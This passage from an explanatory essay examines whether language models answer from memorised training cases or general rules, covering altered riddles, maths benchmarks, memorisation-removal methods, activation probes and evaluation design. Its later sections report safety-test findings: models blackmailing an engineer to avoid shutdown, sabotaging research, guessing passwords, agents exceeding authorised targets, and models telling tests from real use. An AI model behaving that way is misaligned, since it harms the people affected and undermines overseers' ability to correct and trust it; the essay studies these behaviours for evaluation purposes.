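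Perhaps the models noticed the change, took it for a typing error and answered the question they thought the user meant. Yan and colleagues tested this by telling the models that the problems were correct and that they should follow the literal wording. This raised o1's score on the altered problems from 30% to 41%, but the average gap across all the models shrank only from 52 points to 47. Correcting supposed typing errors explains some of the wrong answers, but apparently not most.

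Of the 158 altered problems, 32 were also unusual in having no solution, and many models identified fewer than 10% of these as unsolvable. Training a model to give helpful answers may make it less likely to say that a question has none. But failing all 32 would account for only 20 of the 52 points.

Another part of the gap may come from how Yan and colleagues chose the problems. They picked originals that leading models could solve, but did not select the altered versions this way. Some models will have solved some of the originals by luck, so scores should be somewhat lower on any new set of problems.

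### Whether the altered problems are just harder

A serious objection to the competition problems is that the hard versions are more difficult than the originals, as Huang and colleagues acknowledge. They designed the hard versions to need more advanced mathematics, so even a model that had never seen the originals would have done worse on them.

If memories of particular original problems caused the errors, scores should fall more for problems from the training part of MATH than for those from the test part. For the nine larger models in the study, scores fell by an average of 19 points for training problems and 21 for test problems. This doesn't support the idea that particular training problems were responsible, but it doesn't rule out interference from memory, since the models may have seen both parts.

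The errors themselves provide better evidence. The Builder and Digger task has only two categories, so every error on a conflicting item matches the remembered twin. A mathematics problem has many possible wrong answers, so a model that gives the original problem's answer to an altered version is more likely to have been influenced by the original. Huang and colleagues found that such answers made up less than 10% of errors on the hard problems for all but three models.

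A model can also carry over the old reasoning without repeating the old answer. Huang and colleagues read 20 of each model's errors and attributed 40% of o1-mini's and 25% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's to a remembered method or assumption. With only 20 errors, the true figure for o1-mini could easily be anywhere from about 20% to 60%.

One of the original problems is to find the probability that three people chosen at random from ten at a round table are sitting side by side. The answer is 1/12. In the hard version, the three give presentations in order, and the second presenter must sit between the other two, which makes the answer 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved this version in half of 20 attempts. In 30% of its wrong attempts, it treated the new condition as the old one. Like many people in the Builder and Digger task, the same model was misled on some attempts but not on others.

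The riddles largely avoid the problem of difficulty, because the altered versions required only a literal reading and people found them much easier than the originals. Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025) also tried to make the altered puzzles in *PHANTOM RECALL* as trivial as possible. They wrote 149 variants of 25 classic puzzles and tested 11 models. The leading models were almost perfect on the originals but did worse than people on the variants, often because they gave the original's standard solution.

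People and models may still find different things difficult. The people were at a disadvantage on the original riddles, because the researchers excluded answers from anyone who already knew them. The comparison shows that the altered riddles are not hard in themselves, but not that people who knew the originals by heart would avoid giving the memorized answers to the altered versions.

It would help to add a version of each problem that keeps the altered logic but uses an unfamiliar story. If a model solves that version but not the altered riddle, the familiar wording caused the failure. If it fails both, the logic is too hard for it.

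### A particular riddle or riddles in general

A model could fail on the altered riddles without using any particular stored case. It may have learned a general rule that questions worded like riddles have a trick answer, which is wrong here. If so, it should be equally likely to fail whether or not it remembers the original riddle.

Fascendini and colleagues tested whether models remembered riddles by giving each model the first 40% of a riddle and asking it to continue word for word. Models reproduced up to 43% of the riddles almost exactly. The better a model remembered a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original (an odds ratio of 1.43, where 1 means no relationship) and the less likely it was to solve the altered version (0.76).

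This is the strongest evidence from closed models that particular cases influence answers, because it links signs that a model remembers a case to errors on a conflicting version of it. It also resembles the effect of practice in the Builder and Digger task. But it is a correlation, and the riddles that models remember best are probably the most famous ones, which may differ from the others in how strongly their wording suggests a trick. Famous riddles are also distinctive and frequently repeated, so the result cannot show whether distinctiveness or repetition matters.

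Researchers can't remove a case from a closed model, but they can add one to the prompt. Huang and colleagues showed models the original problem and its solution before asking about an altered version. This helped nearly all the models on the simple versions. On the hard versions, models solved some problems they had previously failed but failed others they had previously solved, so most gained less than 5 points overall. A solved example that closely resembles the new problem can therefore mislead a model. But Chan and colleagues' experiments suggest that models may use examples in a prompt differently from examples in their training data.

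### A human rule-learning task with 112 rules

Researchers can also study a closed model by giving it a task designed for people and comparing its answers with theirs. In *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules*, Loo, Pavlick and Feiman (2025) used an experiment that Piantadosi and colleagues ran in 2016. People saw small sets of objects that varied in size, colour and shape, and had to work out which ones were "wudsy". After each set they learned the correct answers.

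Of the 112 possible rules, 34 depended only on the object itself, such as "circle or blue". The other 78 also depended on the rest of the set, as in "the only blue object". The models received written descriptions of the objects, with the earlier sets and their correct labels in the prompt. The table shows accuracy on the last quarter of about 75 objects.

| Learner | Rules about the object itself | Rules about the whole set |
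|---|---|---|
| People | 93.2% | 79.2% |
| GPT-4 | 98.7% | 73.7% |
| Gemma-7B | 96.9% | 78.4% |

The models did about as well as people, but on the simpler rules a learner could do equally well without finding the rule. Three sizes, three colours and three shapes give only 27 objects. If all are equally common, about 91% of the objects in the last quarter will be repeats of earlier ones. A learner that repeated the old labels for those and guessed at random on the rest would score about 96%. Accuracy on new objects would be more informative.

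Loo and colleagues recognise that accuracy is not enough, so they also asked GPT-4 to state its rule each time. For the simpler rules, the stated rule agreed with 96.3% of GPT-4's labels, which suggests that the explanations and the labels had a common source. But the final stated rule was equivalent to the true one for only 44% of the simpler rules and for none of the others.

Some of these rules look more like lists of cases. When the true rule was "same colour as another object", GPT-4 gave "large circle or medium triangle or (small circle and (not green))", which fitted only 39% of the labels it had been given. Loo and colleagues note that the model seemed to be combining the features of earlier wudsy objects. A learner that remembers cases could describe them in the same way, so stating a rule is weak evidence that a rule produced the answers.

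The researchers then fine-tuned Gemma-7B on people's answers and tested it on new lists of objects. It explained 84.8% of the variance in how many people called each object wudsy, more than the best earlier model of the task, which has logical operators such as "and" and "or" built in. A version of Gemma-7B trained on the correct answers got 92.7% of the labels right but explained only 57.6% of the variance, so the first version's success was not simply due to accuracy.

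The fit was also about as good for 20 rules that the researchers had left out of the fine-tuning, which makes it unlikely that the model had only learned a separate trick for each rule. The improvement did not extend to new rules about which colour was in the majority or minority, so it seems to depend on familiar logical components.

A close fit does not show whether the model uses the same mechanism as people. The data are averages over about 22 people per list, and averages can hide different strategies, as the research on RULEX showed. The researchers also trained the model to imitate people, so it would have learned to reproduce the effects of both memory and rules. Loo and colleagues call their evidence inconclusive about whether the model resembles people in its logical concepts, in how it revises its guesses, or in both.

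The experiment also cannot show whether the models relied on stored training cases. All the relevant examples were in the prompt, and "wudsy" is an invented word with no remembered meaning that could conflict with the rule.

### Proofs of long-open problems

An unsolved mathematical problem is the extreme case of a new problem, because no one has written down the answer. In October 2026, OpenAI released AI solutions to 372 such problems. One was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many optimisation problems. In November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic used the company's models to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Aaronson (2026) reports in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that the proof has 17.4 million lines of code for the proof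 checker Lean. djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, describes frontier systems as superhuman at finding solutions to open problems.

The models could have remembered methods, though not these answers. The mathematician Roman Sauer gives an example in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026). Sauer had used an unusual trick several times, replacing one kind of geometric object with another from a different field. The trick, and two papers based on it, appear in the solutions to two of OpenAI's problems. Sauer calls those solutions deeply creative and describes the two problems as as far apart as they could be. Overall resemblance between problems would be a poor guide to where the trick applies, so the model must have matched something more abstract.

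Other proofs seem to go further beyond existing methods. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) quotes the first impressions of Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked towards the Unique Games Conjecture for many years. She found that the proof introduces a completely new code instead of using either of the two that researchers normally use.

These results show that language models can do more than repeat what they have seen. They do not show how a model makes a routine decision, because an open problem is not a conflicting item. Unlike the altered riddle, it has no well-known answer that could mislead the model. In the Builder and Digger task, too, people could apply the rule but did not always do so.

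The conditions are also very different. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the 372 problems came from about 4,000 that OpenAI had given its model, and that each result took an average of three hours of computing. A model working for that long can try many approaches and discard the ones that fail, including any that it borrowed from a misleadingly similar problem. A model that answers a riddle in one sentence has much less chance to notice that it has solved the wrong one. OpenAI published the prompts and a summary of the model's attempts for only ten of the proofs, so outsiders cannot tell how often its model discarded a borrowed approach.

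## What an evaluation suite can detect about a single decision

An evaluation suite is a set of tests that developers run on a model, usually before releasing it. Most suites measure how often the model answers correctly. With the right items, a suite can also estimate how often remembered cases determine the answers. It is much harder to tell whether a remembered case determined a particular answer, which is what a person affected by that answer would want to know.

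### A test procedure

Suppose an insurer has trained a model on past claims to decide whether to pay a claim or refer it to an investigator. The insurer's rule is to refer any claim above £5,000 that has no receipt. One training claim was for a flooded kitchen, at exactly £5,000 with no receipt, and the insurer paid it. A new claim for a very similar kitchen, also without a receipt, is an agreeing item at £4,800, because the rule and the remembered claim both lead to payment. At £5,200 it is a conflicting item, because the rule requires a referral while the remembered claim still leads to payment. Both new claims are £200 from the limit and from the remembered claim, so they should be about equally hard.

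Evaluators could build several hundred such pairs and use them as follows:

1. Score each item's distinctness before testing. The evaluators find the closest training claim and measure how much further away the competing claims are. They take the distances from a separate model, so that memorisation by the tested model does not affect them.
2. Check that agreeing and conflicting items are equally difficult. People who know the rule but have never seen the training claims should do equally well on both, and so should a model trained without the nearby claims.
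3. Write down a prediction. If the human finding carries over, remembered claims should decide many of the distinct items and few of the confusable ones.
4. Test the model and compare its accuracy on agreeing and conflicting items, separately for each level of distinctness.
5. If the training data are open, remove all the claims near a sample of the items, retrain the model and test it again. Removing the same number of distant claims provides a control.

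### Estimating how often the model copies

Suppose the model copies the category of the nearest training case in a share p of its decisions. In the rest it follows the rule, and gets the answer right with probability r. Copying gives the right answer on agreeing items and the wrong one on conflicting items, so

accuracy on agreeing items = p + (1 − p)r

accuracy on conflicting items = (1 − p)r

The difference between the two is p. If the model gets 94% of the agreeing items and 70% of the conflicting ones right, p is 0.24, and r is 0.70 / 0.76, or about 0.92. With 500 items of each kind, the 95% margin of error on p is

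1.96 × √(0.94 × 0.06 / 500 + 0.70 × 0.30 / 500) ≈ 0.045

These estimates also imply that a model retrained without the nearby claims should get about 92% of both kinds of item right, a rise of 22 points on conflicting items and a fall of 2 on agreeing items. If accuracy on conflicting items stays near 70%, the conflicting items were probably just harder. The prediction assumes that the remaining claims still determine the rule and that the model does not start copying the next-closest claim.

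The same overall scores can hide large differences between items. In this invented breakdown, half of the items are distinct and half are confusable:

| Items | Agreeing | Conflicting | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct | 95% | 55% | 0.40 |
| Confusable | 93% | 85% | 0.08 |
| All | 94% | 70% | 0.24 |

The human finding predicts this pattern. An insurer that knew only the overall figure would underestimate copying on distinct claims and overestimate it on the others.

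The calculation assumes that r is the same for both kinds of item. If the model applies the rule 5 points less accurately on conflicting items, the same scores imply a p of 0.20. A 10-point difference lowers p to 0.16, and a 24-point difference lowers it to zero. The margin of error also assumes that the items are independent. If the 500 pairs were 50 claims with ten minor variations each, the margin could be as large as 0.14.

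The calculation also makes a more basic assumption, that every decision either copies one case or applies the rule. The generalised context model does not fit this assumption, because it combines all the stored cases. On the two Builder and Digger items worked through earlier, a pure exemplar learner would have a p of 0.62 with a sensitivity of 10 but only 0.05 with a sensitivity of 1, although it has no rule at either setting. A high p is therefore evidence that nearby cases influence the answers, but a low p, like an EvR near zero, is not evidence of a rule. Donkin and colleagues found that human strategies are easy to misidentify when researchers consider too few alternatives, and this calculation considers only two.

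### From a set of items to one answer

A p of 0.24 might mean that the model has a 24% chance of copying on each item, or that it always copies on 24% of the items and never on the others. Evaluators can partly distinguish these by asking each question many times. The model's answers to the same conflicting item should vary if copying is a matter of chance, and mostly stay the same if it depends on the item.

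Even when all the assumptions hold, the chance that the model copied a given answer depends on the item and on whether the answer was right:

| Item | Answer | Chance that the model copied |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeing | right | 26% |
| Agreeing | wrong | 0% |
| Conflicting | right | 0% |
| Conflicting | wrong | 80% |

Errors on conflicting items are the most informative. If there were ten possible answers instead of two, and mistakes in applying the rule were spread evenly over the nine wrong ones, an error that matched the nearest case would be a copy 97% of the time. But most routine decisions are probably more like correct answers to agreeing items, of which 26% are copies. In the invented breakdown, that share is 42% for distinct items and 9% for confusable ones. We can't tell from either figure how the model reached any one of those answers.

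Editing the item, as in the tests with altered riddles, gives more specific evidence. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) tests arithmetic problems that models sometimes answered correctly without writing out any reasoning. It uses both edits that change a problem's meaning and paraphrases that keep it. A model that gives its old answer after the meaning changes, and also gets the paraphrase wrong, probably recalled its original answer.

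Each edited problem is still a new decision, though, and a model may calculate one answer after recalling another. Removing a case keeps the original question but changes the model. To study the original decision, researchers have to look at what happened inside the model as it answered.

### Separating memorised from shared computation

One approach uses the curvature of the loss, which is how sharply the model's prediction error rises when its weights change. If a model has memorised a passage, tiny changes to certain combinations of weights ruin its recall, so the loss on that passage is sharply curved.

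Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, reversed this idea by averaging curvature over many passages. The sensitive combinations of weights differ from one memorised passage to the next, so they look almost flat in the average, while combinations that serve many different inputs remain curved. Deleting the flattest parts of the weights should therefore remove memorised material and leave shared computation mostly intact.

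The researchers split each weight matrix into components, each linking one input direction j to one output direction i. The average curvature of a component is approximately

curvature(i, j) = λᵢ × μⱼ

where μⱼ is the average strength of the signals entering along direction j, and λᵢ is the average strength of the error gradients along direction i. They estimated these values from about 20 million tokens. In three layers of OLMo 2 7B, a language model with open training data, they then kept the most curved components, up to 60% of the total curvature, and deleted the rest.

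This edit reduced the share of memorised passages that the model recited exactly from 99.9% to 3.4%. On historical quotations not used to tune the method, the share fell from 99.9% to 16.1%. An earlier method that learns from examples of what to forget left 60% of the quotations intact. The edit also made the model somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text.

Other abilities suffered to very different degrees:

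| Task | Share of original accuracy kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95% to 106% |
| Questions with the source text supplied | 93% to 99% |
| Factual questions answered from memory | 74% to 86% |
| Mathematics with much arithmetic | 66% to 74% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3% to 16% |

Performance dropped far more on rare kinds of fact, such as who runs a particular company, than on common ones. This fits Feldman's theory that rare cases are the ones a learner has to store individually.

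An experiment with an image classifier bears more directly on rules and cases. Merullo and colleagues gave 10% of the training images random labels, which the network could learn only by memorising them. They then edited the network to remove the memorised labels. The share of these images given the memorised label fell from 81.6% to 3.5%, while the share given the true label rose from 10.5% to 66.5%. So the network could still recognise what was in most of these images without its memory of their labels.

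The results suggest that applying the edit to a single decision and checking whether the answer changes would not reliably show whether the model had memorised that answer. Up to 16% of known recitations survive the edit, so the test would miss some memorised answers. The edit also changes at least a quarter of the correct answers to the arithmetic-heavy problems, and nobody knows how many of those the model had memorised. In one problem about three flocks of sheep, the edited model wrote out the same reasoning as the original, then added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. It may have lost a memorised sum or a precise but rarely used mechanism for adding. Merullo and colleagues leave both possibilities open, and they designed the method to study many examples together, not single ones.

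Curvature may not be essential. A simpler edit, which deleted the weakest components of the weights without measuring curvature, did about as well on this model, leaving 3.0% of the passages and 17.5% of the quotations. The curvature-based edit had a clearer advantage in a smaller, 1-billion-parameter model, where it left 28% of the quotations, compared with 40% for the simpler edit.

*Localizing Memorized Regions in Diffusion Models via Coordinate-Wise Curvature Differences* (2026) examines single outputs of image generators. It compares the curvature in a trained model with that in a less-trained version to find which parts of a generated image are memorised. *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) instead relates average curvature over a whole training set to the share of images memorised. Both papers study the reproduction of training images.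 Their methods might not detect when a model classifies a new item by its likeness to a stored one, because the model then reproduces nothing.

### Reading a model's internal activity

Researchers can also examine a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes a question. Hong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for a pattern in these numbers that separates reasoning from recall. They averaged the activations separately for questions that seemed to need reasoning and questions that seemed to need memory, then subtracted one average from the other. The difference is a direction in the space of activations, and any new question can be scored by how far its activations lie along it.

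GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, rated how much reasoning each question in a large benchmark needed. The ratings had a rank correlation of 0.84 with the scores in one model and 0.75 in another. Pushing the activations along the direction also raised Gemma 2 9B's accuracy on the reasoning questions from 29% to 45%, although other gains were small and some results did not change.

This measure produces a number for each decision, but the number may not show how the model reached its answer. GPT-4o rated what each question requires, not how the tested model answered it, and a model could recall the answer to a question that most people would have to work out. Hong and colleagues collected 184 questions that the model got wrong and on which the measure contradicted GPT-4o's rating. Shifting the model's activations to match the rating corrected 21% of the answers. This is weak support for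 the measure because all 184 answers were already wrong, so no change to the model could have lowered its accuracy on them.

Another experiment gives better evidence of memory. Suppressing the direction reduced accuracy more on GSM-Symbolic, the arithmetic problems with new names and numbers, than on the well-known originals, as one would expect if the models partly remembered the originals. The score is not a measure of exemplar use until someone shows that the direction also predicts which answers change when researchers remove similar training cases. Hong and colleagues did not test this, but they recommend studying it.

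High accuracy in this kind of analysis can be misleading. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained a probe, a simple classifier, to identify from a model's activations which of three types of reasoning a question called for. The probe was 100% accurate, but each type of question came from a different dataset with its own wording and format, so it could have been recognising the dataset. When the researchers removed information about format from the activations, accuracy fell to about 33.5%, close to the 33.3% expected from guessing.

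Sahoo and colleagues conclude that format explains the whole result, which goes too far. The information they removed included which dataset each question came from, and this matched its type of reasoning exactly. Removing it would have reduced the probe to guessing even if the model did reason in three different ways. The experiment does show that the original 100% was uninformative. In a separate test, 5 of 20 random pushes to the activations did at least as well as a push of the same size towards one type of reasoning. Dataset differences are less of a problem for Hong and colleagues' result because many of their reasoning and memory questions came from the same benchmark, but the two groups could still differ in subject matter.

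A more fundamental difficulty is that a rule and a memory may both be active in one decision. In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers to add four-digit numbers, using data in which 5% of the answers were wrong. The networks learned to add before they memorised the wrong answers. After 4,000 steps, they gave the correct sum for nearly all the mislabelled problems, although they had never been shown the correct answers to those problems.

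The network still did the addition on problems whose wrong answers it had memorised. At each layer, Du and colleagues read off the network's top prediction for the first digit of the answer. At an intermediate layer, this was the correct digit for about 50% of these problems and the memorised one for about 10%. By the end of the network, the figures were about 0% and 100%. In a second task, networks answered questions such as "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?", and some of the training answers were again wrong. A network could memorise a wrong answer without working out who Adam's mentor was, yet erasing the mentor from its activations made it worse at giving the memorised answer.

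These networks used the rule's intermediate results to recall the case, so they did not make the choice between rule and case that the calculation of p assumes. The people who answered conflicting Builder and Digger items correctly but slowly may have done something similar in reverse. The experiment also suggests that researchers could look inside a network for traces of both answers on a conflicting item. On an agreeing item, the rule and the case give the same answer, so finding that answer early would not show which one produced it.

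### Principles and familiar scenarios in safety tests

The same ambiguity affects tests of whether a model behaves safely. A model may refuse a request because the request breaks a general principle, or because it resembles requests that the model learned to refuse in training. Evaluators can construct agreeing and conflicting items here too:

| Request | By the principle | Most similar training example | Kind of item |
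|---|---|---|---|
| How to build a weapon to hurt a neighbour | refuse | a refused request for a weapon | agreeing |
| How to kill a frozen computer program | help | a refused request about killing a person | conflicting |
| Routine office work in which one step is blackmail | refuse | ordinary office work, done helpfully | conflicting |

Similarly, a model that admits to a coding error may be following a principle about honesty or repeating a kind of confession it practised in training.

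Suppose a model refuses 99% of harmful requests that resemble ones it was trained to refuse, but only 80% of those that resemble ones it was trained to help with. If 95% of the harmful requests in a suite are of the first kind, the model refuses about 98% overall. The weakness would appear only if the evaluators reported the two groups separately.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) provides the most relevant evidence on how training affects this. Anthropic had found that its Claude models sometimes misbehaved in fictional dilemmas. In one, a model about to be shut down discovers that the engineer responsible is having an affair, and can blackmail him. The researchers trained Claude Sonnet 4 on several datasets and measured how often it misbehaved in three such tests, involving blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

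| Additional training | Amount of text (tokens) | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | none | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI also reasons about its values | 30 million | about 3% |
| More of the same, with reasons | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas of their own | 3 million | about 1% |

The training scenarios in the second row closely resembled the tests, and the AI behaved well in every one, so a learner that copied the nearest training case should have done very well after training on them. Adding reasons to the responses made far more difference than this training did. The advice data worked as well as the largest set of dilemmas with about one twenty-eighth of the text, even though the user faced the dilemma in the advice conversations and the AI only had to give advice.

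The held-out results matter more for the question of principles. On a broader automated assessment of misbehaviour, the model trained on advice did best overall, ahead of the models trained on dilemmas like those in the tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model that Anthropic had trained on such dilemmas, almost never resorted to blackmail in the test, but that result was a poor guide to its behaviour elsewhere. In situations unlike its training, it misbehaved far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

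This does not prove that the better models follow principles. The advice data also consisted of examples, which may have been better or more varied. Claude had rewritten each response to fit its constitution, Anthropic's description of the model's intended values. Without that step, the misbehaviour rate was 19% instead of about 1%. The rewriting probably added reasons, but it could have improved the responses in other ways. The researchers also did not remove the advice conversations closest to a test dilemma to see whether the model depended on them.

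Kutasov and colleagues reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19% by training models on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs that were not specifically about blackmail. To check that the models had not just learned to recite the constitution, the researchers compared scores on factual recall with scores on open-ended questions and the blackmail test. Models that recalled the constitution better also did better on the other two. This correlation is encouraging, but more training could improve recall and behaviour separately. The models also described their own beliefs differently from "Claude's" beliefs, which suggests that they had not fully adopted the character they could describe.

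In a cleaner comparison of principles and examples, Anthropic researchers taught each model one of two specifications, documents that explain what a model should value and why. They then trained all the models on the same examples of preferences about cheese. The models went on to show different values in unrelated areas such as art and transport, each in line with its own specification. The shared cheese examples cannot explain that difference. Models taught a specification without the examples generalised less well than models given both. The experiment shows that stated reasons can determine how a model extends its examples, at least for harmless preferences.

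An evaluation suite can also hold out whole principles. *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning* (2026) describes training five models on 125 principles and testing them on 16 others, as well as on subject areas absent from training. This is a harder test than new requests under the training principles. But the held-out principles came from the same sources as the training principles, so some may be close to them in meaning. A score for how far each held-out principle is from the training set would make the results easier to interpret.

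Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* argues that training a model on scenarios that look like tests may make it better at noticing when it is being tested. Anthropic reports that the internal activity of Claude Sonnet 5 largely distinguishes evaluations from real use, though with only modest effects on behaviour so far. If those effects grow, an estimate of p from a test suite may not apply to the same model in ordinary use, however well the evaluators match their items.

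### What developers report

Developers try to keep tests separate from training. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, states that the company's alignment tests do not share tools, prompts or detailed scenario designs with training, except where marked. Many of the tests also cover behaviour that the training did not directly target. This excludes the most obvious overlap, but it does not show how similar each test scenario is to its closest training scenario. Two scenarios can be worded differently and still call for the same remembered response.

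The card also describes a training scenario that affected behaviour elsewhere. A small number of training tasks showed the model a login screen without giving it a password, and rewarded it for guessing one. Anthropic then tested its models in environments that had not had this fault in training, and the models tried to guess passwords every time. Anthropic has removed the faulty tasks from later training runs. Those runs will resemble an imperfect case-removal experiment, because the later models will differ in other ways too.

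OpenAI built a test for GPT-6 Astra based on an incident in which its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did. This large improvement could reflect a general respect for limits or training on similar situations. A general respect for limits would be more likely to carry over to unfamiliar situations. OpenAI's other safety tests include requests drawn from real use and from human attempts to provoke bad behaviour. OpenAI also retests its models on known jailbreaks, which are ways of getting round safeguards, and searches for new ones. Reporting the results for old and new jailbreaks separately would give a rough comparison of familiar and unfamiliar items.

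For tests of ability, developers pay more attention to overlap with the training data. After GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of hacking ability, OpenAI built a new version covering June to August 2026 because it was concerned about contamination. Anthropic's model scored 91% without tools on a set of 49 mathematics problems based on June 2026 papers. Anthropic warns that the training data may include some of those papers and says that it has not checked. For another benchmark, Anthropic blocks websites known to discuss the questions, which prevents the model from looking up answers during the test but does not affect what it remembers from training.

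The closest thing to a score for a single decision comes from Anthropic's earlier report on Claude Mythos Preview. According to *Benchmark Contamination*, a Claude model compared each of the tested model's software fixes with the reference solution and rated, from 0 to 1, how likely the fix was to have been memorised. Such ratings can identify suspicious answers, but a fix may match the reference solution because there is only one sensible way to write it. Wang and colleagues could calculate how well their artificial grammar alone should predict each string, but nobody has an equally exact baseline for software.

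People outside the companies cannot measure how similar a test item is to the training data. In its public summary for the EU's AI Act, OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra's training data contained more than 10 trillion tokens of text and more than 1 billion images, and describes the sources in general terms. That is far too little detail to find the training case closest to a test item. The companies could run that search and publish results for near and distant items without releasing the data. For safety tests, they could also say whether the closest training example called for the same response as the test or the opposite one.
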